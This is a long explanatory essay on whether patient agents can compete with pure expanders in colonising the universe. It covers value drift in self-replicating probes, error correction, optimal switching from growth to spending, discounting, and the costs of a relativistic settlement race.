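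The obvious remedy is to launch probes first and deliberate afterwards. Shulman suggests that probes could carry an order to obey messages that follow behind the frontier. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes the same idea, with small craft carrying an AI system and microscopic robots that would build up an industry on arrival, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

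Messages travel at light speed, so they can catch up with ships. If the ships travel at 99 per cent of light speed, Ord's figures imply that a message sent about 150 million years after them could still get to every galaxy they can reach. A civilisation could claim its territory without delay and still have far longer than humans have existed to decide what to do with it.

But a probe that takes orders is open to manipulation. Christiano argues that if an AI system does whatever a particular person wants, anyone who can change what that person wants can redirect the system. A rival might forge a message to the probe, or influence the people who send the real ones. Cryptography can guard against forgery, but it is harder to protect a civilisation from being talked out of its values while it reflects on them.

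Having a goal can also be an advantage. Launching the first probes would take enormous resources, and few people would be inspired to contribute to filling the universe with Locusts. Shulman argued that probes which promised to build something people wanted would attract more support. In the second model, a century's head start would offset a handicap of 6 parts in a billion all the way to the horizon.

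### Can the goal survive the journey?

Ord worries that a civilisation's values could drift so far over billions of years that it fails to achieve its original aims and something very different takes its place. This might not be a change for the worse. Christiano is fairly relaxed about ordinary drift between human generations, because our own values came about that way. But patient agents can lose the race with expanders through drift. If the Eudaimonians no longer want happy lives when they reach the last galaxy, they will have spread as widely as the Locusts but won't use their resources to create those lives.

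Random copying errors are the easiest source of drift to prevent. Living things mutate because they copy their genes imperfectly. Shulman argues that computers can compare several copies of the same data and use error-correcting codes, which store extra information to detect and repair damage. This should make significant mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in animals.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, concludes that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. An estimate of the extra storage this would take, given in reply to a reader's question, assumes that each stored bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any given day, a rate based on ordinary computer memory. The scheme stores each bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value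 once a day, so an error becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. For a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a billion years, the chance of even one permanent error is about 0.01 per cent.

Accidents can destroy a whole store, so the scheme keeps five stores in different places and replaces any failed store within a day. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day, the chance of losing all five at once during a billion years would be about 0.04 per cent. Altogether, the data takes up 25 times its original space. Only a few crucial files need this much protection, though it would be a serious burden if it applied to everything an agent ever computed.

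For a gigabyte of instructions, this raises Shulman's handicap from 1 trillionth to 25 trillionths. In the second model, with rivals 10 light years apart, the slower civilisation would then lose about 3 per cent of its half. The expander has to protect its engine designs in the same way, so the patient agent's only extra burden is protecting the goal. But Carlsmith points out that some agents may not mind if their successors want something else, and those agents save the resources that others use to prevent it.

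The calculation assumes that somebody supplies power and replaces worn-out hardware. Probes between galaxies would have to do both themselves, and Ord notes that they would need to last for millions of years and still be able to slow down and found a settlement. Error-correcting codes also protect only the data, but a machine can inherit other faults from the machine that built it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a badly made robot arm that builds other arms with the same defect, although the blueprint is unchanged.

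Faults of this kind could get worse with every generation. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) compares probes with living cells, in which ribosomes (the structures that make proteins) help make new ribosomes. If the ribosomes' accuracy is below a threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until the system collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells normally operate above the threshold, where the error rate settles at a stable level. An error catastrophe among probes would stop both expanders and patient agents, so it wouldn't give either an advantage.

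Astronomers have argued about mutant probes since the 1980s, because self-copying probes should have reached Earth by now if anyone had built them. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought no wise civilisation would build them, since a mutant might multiply until it had turned the whole galaxy into copies of itself. Frank Tipler had already argued that engineers could design the probes so that any mutant would be unable to work.

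Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sides with Tipler and suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from a file that shows whether the file has changed. Wiley also points out that filling a galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer.

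The comparison is less reassuring for the whole affectable universe. Settling 10²² stars would take about as many replications as there are cell divisions in a million human lives, and many of those people would get cancer. At this scale, the argument depends on engineers doing much better than evolution. They probably can, because they could check each copy against a master stored elsewhere, which cells can't do with their genes.

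Checksums don't stop an agent from changing its mind. If an AI system keeps its goal in a separate file, protecting the file may be enough. But human values seem to be many habits and intuitions mixed up with the rest of our thinking, and if AI systems turn out to be similar, any new experience could change their values. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping copies of the original system and reloading one from time to time to check on its successors. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

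A critic of that paper objected that the original might share its successors' weaknesses. Suppose one system finds an argument that a new design of happy mind is twice as efficient, and the argument is persuasive because it exploits a flaw in how all these systems reason. The reloaded original would be persuaded too. The reply was that a civilisation could test arguments under many conditions, or could be extremely conservative and give most of its systems narrow jobs that involve no thinking about ethics.

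The reply admits that a permanent ban on ethical thinking seems like a bad idea. A temporary ban suits a patient agent much better. Probes in the growth phase need to be good at navigation, mining and engineering, and can leave questions about the good life until later. They would still have to deal with rivals, and the case for lasting institutions is weakest against rivals. The reply accepts that intelligent opponents could disrupt an institution that random errors could not.

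### Selection within a lineage

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) starts from very different assumptions: "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values", colonies free to act on those values, and a wave of settlement that lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. Under these conditions, the leading colonists travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the founders wanted.

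Error correction removes mutability, but Hanson's premise requires only mutability or initial variety among lineages, not both. If the first wave contains many lineages with different habits, the fastest will take over the front even if every lineage copies itself perfectly. A patient lineage therefore has to keep its goal fixed but still be able to change everything else, so that it can adopt a better engine as soon as a rival invents one.

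Selection within a lineage needs variation, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, uses Price's equation to show how much. In the equation's simplest form, the average value of a trait changes each generation by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. The covariance is large only if individuals differ in the trait, differ in how much they reproduce, and those differences are correlated. If nearly all probes are exact copies, they vary too little for the average to change much.

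The change also has to build up over many generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. The number of generations in an expansion across the universe depends on how far each probe flies before it stops to reproduce. The table shows the advantage a variant would need in each generation to go from a thousandth as common as the original to equally common by the time the frontier reaches the horizon.

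| Length of each flight | Generations to the horizon | Advantage needed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.65 billion | 4 parts in a billion |
| 5 million light years | 3,300 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion light years | about 17 | about 50% |
| Direct from home | 1 | 1,000 times as many offspring |

Selection has more than a billion chances to act on a lineage that moves from star to star, so even a minute advantage would spread, but it has almost none on a lineage that sends probes straight to distant galaxies. There may be enough energy for direct flights, since Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would power spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. Each probe would still have to fill its own galaxy. With 100 billion stars to settle, this takes about 37 generations if the population doubles each time, or four if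 every probe builds a thousand more. A patient agent can therefore limit evolution among its probes by sending them on long flights and having each one build many more.

Long flights may slow a lineage's expansion. Hanson's colonists choose the flight distance that keeps them at the front, so if short flights were faster, a lineage that avoided them to prevent one kind of loss would suffer another by falling behind.

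The most dangerous mutation for a patient agent is the simple loss of a probe's instructions for what to do after the growth phase. That probe and all its descendants would be pure expanders. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complicated. If a machine is supposed to stop copying itself when a switch trips, one mutation that breaks the switch can start an endless chain of copies. The commenter applied the same reasoning to Hanson's colonists, since a type that is very rare at the start can come to dominate the frontier.

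How fast the mutants would spread depends on how much they gain by losing the goal. If the patient agent behaves exactly like an expander during the growth phase, a probe that loses the goal saves only the resources needed to carry it. With Shulman's advantage of a trillionth, the mutants' numbers relative to the original would grow by less than 0.2 per cent even after 1.65 billion generations. The mutants would gain much more if the goal made the other probes hold something back, for example by refusing to burn matter they hoped to use later.

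The drawback of copying an expander so closely is that selection doesn't protect the patient agent's plans for later. A probe that loses its desire to expand stops sending out offspring, so selection keeps removing such failures from an expander's lineage. A patient agent's plans for later don't affect how its probes behave for billions of years, so probes with damaged plans spread as well as the others. Only the error correction protects those plans, and their first real test comes at saturation. Before then, the probes would have to check them deliberately, by comparing copies or running small trials of conversion. Ord notes that neighbouring groups of galaxies will have time to exchange messages hundreds of times before expansion separates them, so probes in different groups could check one another's copies.

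Another safeguard is to limit the number of generations. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes combining error correction with a Hayflick limit, named after the limit on how many times normal human cells can divide. A probe would count the generations since the first launch and stop reproducing at a set number. This would end any mutant line whose counter still worked. The limit would have to be high enough for the lineage to reach the horizon, which again favours long flights.

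Some mutants might attack their relatives. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that stop recognising their own kind and start consuming them, and suggests that natural selection could then produce many different species of probe. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand had argued that such predators would hold back the whole expansion. Wiley replies that the predators could never catch the frontier, because the other probes are moving outwards at top speed in every direction and the predators also have to stop to reproduce. This answer is enough for an agent that cares only about how far the frontier gets, but a patient agent needs the galaxies behind the frontier, where the predators would be feeding.

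## When should a patient agent stop growing and start spending?

An agent whose goal survives the journey still has to choose when to stop growing and act on that goal. Switching too early means giving up growth, and switching too late leaves little time to use what the agent has gathered. Economists and biologists have solved simpler versions of this problem for factories, plants and insect colonies. Applying their results to patient agents in space is only an analogy, but the trade-off is similar.

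### The switching rule

Suppose an agent's capital produces output at a rate *g*, so that 100 units produce 3 units a year if *g* is 3 per cent. The agent can add the output to its capital or consume it, but it can't consume the capital itself. Everything ends in year *T*, and the agent wants to consume as much as possible in total, no matter when.

At time *t*, a unit of output is worth 1 if the agent consumes it. If the agent adds it to capital instead, the extra capital produces *g* units a year until the end, or *g*(*T* − *t*) in all. Reinvesting is therefore better as long as more than 1/*g* years remain, and consuming is better after that. The best plan is to reinvest everything until

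*t* = *T* − 1/*g*

and then consume everything. Calculus gives the same answer. An agent that starts with one unit and switches at time *s* has e^(*gs*) units by then. It consumes *g*e^(*gs*)(*T* − *s*) in total, which is largest when *s* = *T* − 1/*g*.

With 3 per cent growth and a thousand years, the best time to switch from growth to spending is about 33 years before the end. The same would be true with a million years, because the length of the spending period depends only on the growth rate, *g*. An agent that switches 67 years before the end consumes 74 per cent of the maximum, and one that switches 10 years before the end consumes 60 per cent. An agent that consumed a tenth of its output every year would get only about 1.5 per cent, because it would grow more slowly for the whole thousand years.

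If the agent can also consume its capital, it should reinvest until the last moment and then consume everything at once, which gives it 2.7 times as much as it would get if it couldn't consume its capital. Galaxies fall between these two cases, because stars that powered probe launches can later power happy lives, but people need time to live them.

An abrupt switch from growing to spending is best if twice as much consumption is twice as good. *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* (2015) reports that a complete switch is always optimal in models where growth and reproduction trade off linearly. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival* (2018) concludes that diminishing returns favour a gradual shift. A utilitarian who adds up happy lives fits the linear case, but someone who wants a comfortable life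 doesn't, because the first few comforts matter most.

Diminishing returns need not make an agent spend much early on. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and the agent can consume its capital and doesn't care when it does so. Each year, its best plan is to divide its current capital by the number of years left and spend that amount. With 30 billion years left, it spends a 30-billionth of its capital in the first year. Halfway to the deadline, it has half as much as if it had spent nothing.

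### The turnpike theorem

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied how to plan the growth of an economy that starts with one mix of capital goods and must end with another. If the plan is long enough, the planner should spend most of it producing whichever mix grows fastest, even if that differs from the mix required at the end. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, quote the comparison that gave the turnpike theorem its name: "It is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads." The minor roads may be quicker for a short trip, but on a long one it is faster to take the turnpike, a fast toll road, even if getting on and off it adds some distance.

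Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the turnpike is a fixed state instead of a path of steady growth. In a plan of length *T*, the best path at time *t* differs from the turnpike by at most a constant times (e^(−ν*t*) + e^(−ν(*T* − *t*))), where ν is a positive number that doesn't depend on *T*. The first term reflects the starting point and the second the destination. Both are tiny in the middle of a long plan, so making the plan longer adds time near the turnpike and hardly changes the ends.

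This is close to Shulman's argument. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts have different final goals, but if the time horizon is long enough, both should spend nearly all of it expanding in the same way. However, the theorem concerns a single planner with no rivals. In a race, even a brief departure from that pattern at the start could let a competitor take territory first.

### The same switch in plants and insects

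An annual plant dies at the end of the season, so its leaves are useful only because they help it make seeds. In the 1970s the biologist Dan Cohen worked out how such a plant should divide its energy between leaves and seeds. In the simplest case, it should grow only leaves for most of the season and then make only seeds.

The growth rate of a real plant changes with the weather. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) shows that such a plant should flower when the daily growth rates for the rest of the season add up to 1. That sum is the amount of seed that one extra unit of leaf will produce by the end of the season, so when it falls to 1, the plant does just as well by making one unit of seed straight away. If the growth rate is a constant *g*, the plant should flower at *T* − 1/*g*, where *T* is the end of the season.

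Yoh Iwasa and Cohen found the same formula for perennial plants in 1989, starting from a model with 28 parameters. Park, Jackson and colleagues tested it in *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (2026), using purple loosestrife from 15 places in Sweden and goldenrod from eight. Botanists had raised each species in a single garden, so differences in flowering time reflected the plants' origins. The flowering times fitted the predicted curve once Park and colleagues let growth rates vary with season length at each place of origin. But they estimated this variation from the flowering times instead of measuring growth, so the experiments support the shape of the curve better than the exact formula.

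Stephen Macevicz and George Oster found a similar switch in 1976 for wasp and bee colonies that last one summer. Workers gather the food, but only the young queens live on to found new colonies. The colony should produce only workers at first, then only queens and males. The lecture notes *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* derive the switching time as *T* + (1/μ) ln(1 − μ/*b*), where *b* is the rate at which workers can produce new workers and μ is the rate at which they die. If μ is very small, this is almost exactly *T* − 1/*b*.

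Worker deaths make the switch earlier, because a worker that may die soon is a poorer investment. In *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) estimated that each worker of one German bee species can raise 0.15 offspring a day and that 5 per cent of workers die each day. With these rates, the formula puts the switch about eight days before the end of a 50-day season, compared with just under seven if no workers died. A patient agent whose equipment wears out should also switch a little earlier.

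Many real colonies switch gradually, producing workers and queens at the same time for a while. Mitesser and colleagues found that only extreme uncertainty about season length favours such a mixture, while moderate uncertainty makes the best switch earlier but not gradual. Biologists have often explained gradual switching as insurance against this uncertainty, but the result suggests that the explanation works only in extreme cases.

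A patient agent might respond to uncertainty about the deadline differently from bees, because it has only one season. Bees have one season after another, and a single disastrous year can wipe out the gains of many good ones. If a patient agent cares only about the average result, this uncertainty gives it no reason to switch early. It may even do better to switch later, because it can lose no more than its short spending period if the end comes earlier than expected, but could gain far more if the end comes later. If ending up with nothing would be unacceptable to the agent, it should switch early, as bees do.

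Disagreement can also make the switch earlier. A colony's queen and workers have different genetic interests, and *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (2019) finds that a colony switches sooner when they share control than when either controls it alone. It is unclear whether this would also hold for a civilisation whose members want different things.

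Following the rule exactly requires knowledge of the future, which plants lack. Many flower once enough warmth has accumulated since spring. Johansson and Bolmgren show that this can be optimal if the total warmth is the same every year. But in an unusually long or warm season, the plant flowers earlier when it should flower later. A probe that started conversion after a fixed number of generations could make a similar mistake if the growth phase lasted longer than its designers expected. It would do better to estimate how much growth was left, but that amount depends on how dark energy behaves in the future.

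### How discounting undoes patience

Discounting means valuing something less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a happy life a century from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as one today.

If growth is exponential, moderate discounting changes the plan very little. In *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, Huong (2020) proved a version of the switching rule that includes discounting and a growing workforce. The economy should save everything until a final period and then save nothing. If the plan is shorter than that final period, it should never save. With 3 per cent growth and a constant workforce, the final period lasts 33 years without discounting, 41 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent and 55 years at 2 per cent. At discount rates above 3 per cent, the agent should spend everything from the start.

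Growth across space can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light. If an agent spreads in every direction at a constant speed, its territory grows as the cube of time. After *t* years, the territory's growth rate is 3/*t* per year, which eventually falls below any discount rate greater than zero. If the agent spends everything in year *t*, the discounted value is proportional to *t*³e^(−*rt*), where *r* is its discount rate. This is largest at *t* = 3/*r*. The best time to stop expanding is the same if the agent instead spends a steady income from its territory for ever.

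| Discount rate per year | Best time to spend | How far a frontier near light speed has got |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | Some of the nearer stars |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 years | Past the centre of the Milky Way |
| 1 in a million | 3 million years | Just past Andromeda |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion years | About half of all reachable galaxies |

The last row slightly understates how patient an agent must be. After 30 billion years, cosmic expansion has made growth slower than cubic, so an agent would need a discount rate of about 4 in 100 billion or lower to keep growing. A rate that looks negligible in human affairs is therefore enough to make an agent stop growing early.

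Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving in 1928, thought it ethically indefensible to value enjoyments less merely because they come later. A patient agent needs to follow this principle almost perfectly. A constant yearly chance of losing everything has the same effect as discounting, even if the agent values all times equally.

### What waiting costs without discounting

An agent that doesn't discount the future loses only the use it could have made of its resources while it waited. Reaching nearly all the affectable galaxies takes about 10¹¹ years, and the smallest stars may keep shining for around 10¹⁴. If the agent can use its territory at a steady rate throughout that time, it loses about a thousandth of the total by waiting for growth to end.

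Even the last stretch of growth is worth waiting for. A frontier moving near light speed needs another 40 billion years to go from 90 to 99 per cent of the affectable galaxies. Waiting gives the agent 10 per cent more territory and takes up 0.04 per cent of the time the agent has to use it.

An agent that could use only starlight would lose more by waiting. Bright stars burn out within billions of years, so most of their light would be gone before conversion started, and the dim stars that last longest give off little light at any one time. An agent that could stop stars from burning, or that had better ways to get energy from matter, would lose much less. Some agents might prefer to wait, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe.

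### Switching behind the frontier

A patient agent doesn't have to convert everything at once. Once the frontier is too far away for a settlement to help it, that settlement can convert while distant probes keep expanding.

How soon the home civilisation can start conversion depends on the speed of the ships. If they travel at 99 per cent of light speed, it has only about 150 million years to send anything that will reach the most distant settlers. It could therefore start conversion after less than 1 per cent of the time needed to reach 90 per cent of the territory. If the ships travel at half of light speed, signals can leave home up to about 12 billion years later and still arrive. The home civilisation would probably stop being useful well before either limit, since help that arrives at the end of the growth phase has little effect. A second fleet at the same speed would never catch up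 with the first.

Early conversion also lets the agent test its plan. If the home civilisation finds a flaw in its design for happy lives, it can send a correction to settlements that haven't started yet.

Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* discusses what happens to places the frontier has left behind. If every settler cared only about returning to the front, these regions would be mostly empty, with the best resources gone. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally uses a tiny fraction of its resources for something else, far behind the frontier. Settlers who stay behind can develop their own place, then send probes to the deserted ones nearby. In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson recommended this part of the chapter for its discussion of when to switch to using places that have fallen too far behind.

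Hanson argues that competition at the frontier selects against leaving settlers behind, though "only weakly". These settlers' behaviour could therefore be fairly arbitrary, depending on details of how their ancestors' behaviour was encoded. This is good for a patient agent, because its goal doesn't have to help it compete. The instructions for pursuing that goal only have to survive until its settlements are far enough behind the frontier.

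A patient agent might even end up with more territory than its share of the frontier would suggest. In Hanson's model, the first settlers to develop a place can hold it easily, so the later population depends on who left settlers behind as well as on who passed through. Suppose pure expanders make up nine tenths of the frontier and put everything into the next launch, while patient agents make up the other tenth and leave a few settlers at each stop. The patient settlers could then spread into the places the expanders abandoned, though they would find only the resources the expanders hadn't used. If the expanders valued holding territory and left guards behind, the settlers might find nothing to take.

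Local switching helps an agent that discounts, but mainly within its own galaxy. A ship takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, even at close to light speed. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, whatever the ship achieves there is worth less than 10^(−10,000) of its undiscounted value, so the agent would have no reason to launch it.

### Does selection favour patience?

Economists have good reasons to expect patient agents to do better than impatient ones. In 1980 Robert Becker analysed a model economy in which households discount the future at different rates and can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Ramsey had conjectured something similar in 1928.

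Small differences in patience can lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, earn the same return on it, and value every doubling of their consumption as much as any other. Each should spend a fraction of its wealth every year equal to its discount rate. If the rates are 1 and 2 per cent, the more patient agent will be about 22,000 times as rich as the other after a thousand years.

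Markets reward the right approach to risk as well as patience. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that, among traders who save the same share of their wealth, wealth shifts towards those who invest to maximise its long-run growth rate. Traders with other attitudes to risk can behave rationally, given what they want, and still lose nearly all of their share of the market. A patient agent therefore has to copy an expander's approach to risk as well as its saving.

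Selection for patience doesn't give a patient agent an advantage over a pure expander, though. The most patient household in Becker's model stops accumulating capital when the return falls to its discount rate, and then consumes its income. A pure expander would keep saving. If both reinvest everything during the growth phase, competition in that phase won't favor either one, even though only the patient agent plans to stop.

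Hanson reached a related result for settlers in the 1998 paper. Once a wave of settlement reaches a steady pattern, successful settlers have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, because the value of a new settlement depends on its position relative to the wave and not on the date. A return in a billion years is as good as one tomorrow if it arrives equally close to the front, but settlers discount returns that fall behind.

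This leads to another switching rule. A settlement should put everything into growth while its growth rate is higher than the rate at which delay reduces the value of its probes. When the two rates become equal, it should spend nearly all its capital on launching probes. So Hanson's model favours patience that serves further expansion. These settlers would refuse to invest in a plan to create happy lives in a region that the frontier left long ago.

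The most impatient agents would leave the frontier first. If each agent followed the 3/*r* rule, one with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year would stop expanding after 300 years, and one with a rate of one in a million would stop after 3 million. By 30 billion years, the only agents left on the frontier would be those that barely discount and pure expanders, which have no reason to stop. Selection can only favour patient agents that already exist. If none of the initial agents is patient enough, pure expanders will take whatever the others leave unclaimed.

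### Goals that cannot wait

Some goals have deadlines much earlier than saturation. An agent that wants to help people alive today has to do so within their lifetimes, unless it can store them and revive them later. The same is true of keeping a promise to a living person or preserving a language that is about to disappear.

Once a civilisation can use most of the Sun's energy, these goals may take very little of it. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Supplying everyone alive at today's level would therefore be a proportionally smaller burden than the one-trillionth slowdown that Shulman thought extra data might cause a probe. Until a civilisation has that much energy, looking after people takes a large share of economic output, so it could delay the first launches. The delay would matter much only if a rival was ready to launch.

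Patience is harder for an agent whose goals create new urgent tasks wherever it goes. An agent committed to relieving suffering as soon as it finds it can't wait until it has reached the last galaxy. It might have to spend resources at every stop while its rivals moved on. Hanson notes that agents may be happy to lose the race if they think winning would require too much sacrifice, and an agent with this kind of goal might reasonably accept a smaller territory.

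## How much do rivals burn in the race?

An agent can keep its goal intact, switch at the perfect moment and still end up with very little if keeping pace with its rivals means using up the galaxies it captures. Hanson raised this worry in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. A commons is a resource that nobody owns and anybody can take, such as a fishery. People tend to overuse it because somebody else will take whatever they leave.

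### Hanson's leading edge

Hanson treats space as almost empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed is a probe that can found a colony. When one lands at a free oasis, the colony grows for a while and then spends what it has on launching more seeds. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them in flight. Suppose the colony has resources *R* left after building a launch site, each seed costs *C*, and it takes *A* launches for one seed to survive the flight. The average number of seeds that get through is then

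*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*).

Colonists can increase *R* by waiting longer before launch, *C* by using faster or tougher seeds, and *A* by making longer flights. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

Suppose each colony at the leading edge launches a million seeds and a thousand survive to found new colonies. Its descendants multiply a thousandfold every generation, far more than they need to survive. A colony that launched a little earlier, or sent its seeds a little faster, might have only 900 survivors, but they would land first, while the oases were still free. Their descendants become the new leading edge. Another lineage then overtakes them in the same way, and this continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. By then *G* has fallen to 1, so on average only one of the million seeds from each oasis survives to found a colony.

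Colonists at the edge would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If the danger per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hard to destroy replaces *A* with its square root. A million tougher seeds are then worth as much as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each.

These results hold only if colonists' values vary or can change, and if there are enough generations for selection to act on those values. Each seed flies past many oases before it lands, but its flight is short compared with the whole journey. Sandberg notes that direct flights to distant galaxies would involve far fewer generations.

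Hanson's paper reaches a less bleak conclusion than its title suggests. It compares settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling, "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists at the front want only what they can use quickly, and collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its matter may take too long to be worthwhile for them. Hanson suggested that a wave of colonists could have passed through our part of space long ago and left behind all the unused starlight and gas we see.

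A patient agent might therefore do fairly well even if it arrived late. Hanson allows for slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who use what the first wave left. A wave that started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume.

### What speed costs

Whether racers burn more than a small share of their resources depends partly on physics. Sandberg considers a group that can turn mass freely into energy. It makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes' speed can be expressed as a Lorentz factor, γ, which is a moving object's total energy divided by its energy at rest. The factor is 1 at rest and grows without limit as a probe approaches light speed. In Sandberg's model γ = 1/*f*, so a group that makes half its mass into probes can launch them at a Lorentz factor of 2,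 and one that uses a tenth for probes can reach 10.

Probes also have to stop, and a probe that brakes with its own engine must carry fuel that the launch has to accelerate too. The table uses Sandberg's formulas and assumes a perfect engine that turns mass into light. The last column assumes that the probe maintains its speed throughout the journey.

| Lorentz factor | Speed (% of light speed) | Launch mass, in payloads | Launch energy, in payloads turned into energy | Share of the affectable universe within reach |
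|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 5.8 | 12 | 84% |
| 10 | 99.5 | 19.9 | 180 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 99.995 | 200 | 20,000 | 99.985% |

Raising a probe's Lorentz factor from 2 to 10 makes it only 15 per cent faster, but brings 50 per cent more galaxies within reach. The launch takes nine times as much energy per kilogram, and each payload needs more than five times the launch mass, so the total energy rises about 48-fold. A factor of 100 takes 110 times as much energy as a factor of 10 and brings 1.5 per cent more galaxies within reach.

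Even a 48-fold increase in energy is small compared with the resources the probes can reach. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, turned into probes and energy, could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at 96 per cent of light speed. If the group first needs to gather more material, the region it must harvest stays small. Its radius grows only with the cube root of the energy, so 48 times the energy requires a region 3.6 times as wide.

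Reach is a poor measure in a race, though, because a small difference in speed can decide who arrives first. Suppose one civilisation travels at a Lorentz factor of 10 and a rival 10 light years away travels at 100. The first is half a per cent slower, and in the earlier model of two spreading civilisations it would get only a sphere about 1,000 light years in radius. So both have a reason to keep increasing their speed long after this stops bringing new galaxies within reach.

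Energy alone would not make the race ruinous. If the engines were perfect and nothing got in the way, an agent could remove almost all of its speed disadvantage against any possible rival without using up one star. A probe travelling within a trillionth of the speed of light has a Lorentz factor of about 700,000, and sending it uses up about a trillion times the payload's mass. Sandberg mentions published designs with payloads of 30 grams and 500 tonnes. Sending 30 grams to each of the 20 billion affectable galaxies at that speed would take less than 1 per cent of the Moon's mass, and sending 500 tonnes to each would take half a per cent of the Sun's.

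A probe made of ordinary matter would break up well before it reached such a speed. Sandberg estimates that a collision is fatal if the impact energy exceeds the energy that holds the probe's atoms together. For a dust grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, a diamond probe would need to weigh at least 3.4 kilograms to survive at a Lorentz factor of 2 and 31 kilograms at 10. A 30-gram probe could not safely go faster than 13 per cent of light speed. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter, so the danger depends on how many unusually large ones there are.

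Gas heats a probe even where there is no dust. At a Lorentz factor of 2, the thin gas between the stars delivers 46,000 watts per square metre to the front of a probe, over 30 times the strength of sunlight near Earth. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12. A thin rod a metre long could reach 96 before getting that hot, because it has so little surface facing forwards.

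These speed limits apply to every racer. A better probe shape raises them with fewer resources than burning many stars would, and a patient agent can copy that shape. Extra mass does help against dust, since Sandberg finds that doubling a probe's mass cuts the gap between its speed and light speed to a quarter. But heat and other radiation damage eventually cap the speed, however heavy the probe is.

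The argument that high speed takes few resources is weaker if engines are poor. The fusion rocket in Sandberg's report expels its exhaust at about 12 per cent of light speed. To brake from a Lorentz factor of 2, it would need a launch mass 64,000 times its payload, and from a factor of 10, 84 billion times. An agent with such engines might settle for half of light speed, which takes a launch mass about 100 times the payload. A rival willing to use a million times more could travel at 98 per cent of light speed, so a willingness to waste resources would give it a decisive lead. Braking by some other means, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the surrounding gas, would remove much of the problem.

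### When one side is richer

Sandberg also considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time, again assuming that nobody attacks owned territory. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets and use its surplus to make its own faster.

Holding resources back puts an agent at a serious disadvantage. Suppose an expander launches probes at a Lorentz factor of 2, and a patient agent with equal resources keeps a tenth of them for later. If the patient agent builds the same probes, it can launch them at a Lorentz factor of only 1.8, which makes them 4 per cent slower. It then loses nearly every galaxy in order to save a tenth of its home system. It would do much better to spend everything on the first launch, since the home system is a tiny part of what is at stake.

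The poorer group can aim at fewer targets and send faster probes to them. The richer group can do the same if it finds out in time, so the poorer group benefits from keeping its plans secret and choosing targets at random. It may also benefit from launching early and stealthily. The richer group has less reason to hurry, because better technology can make up for a delay. Over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion is worth a one-year wait.

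Gathering resources first can also beat launching at once. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes at 83 per cent of light speed to a target 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The other group's probes can reach only 55 per cent of light speed, so they would take 361 years. If this group settles the nearest stars first and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least 7 years but less than 40. The richer group could have done the same, but it made the mistake of using all its resources at the start. An expander that wants to win therefore has to save resources for a while, as a patient agent does.

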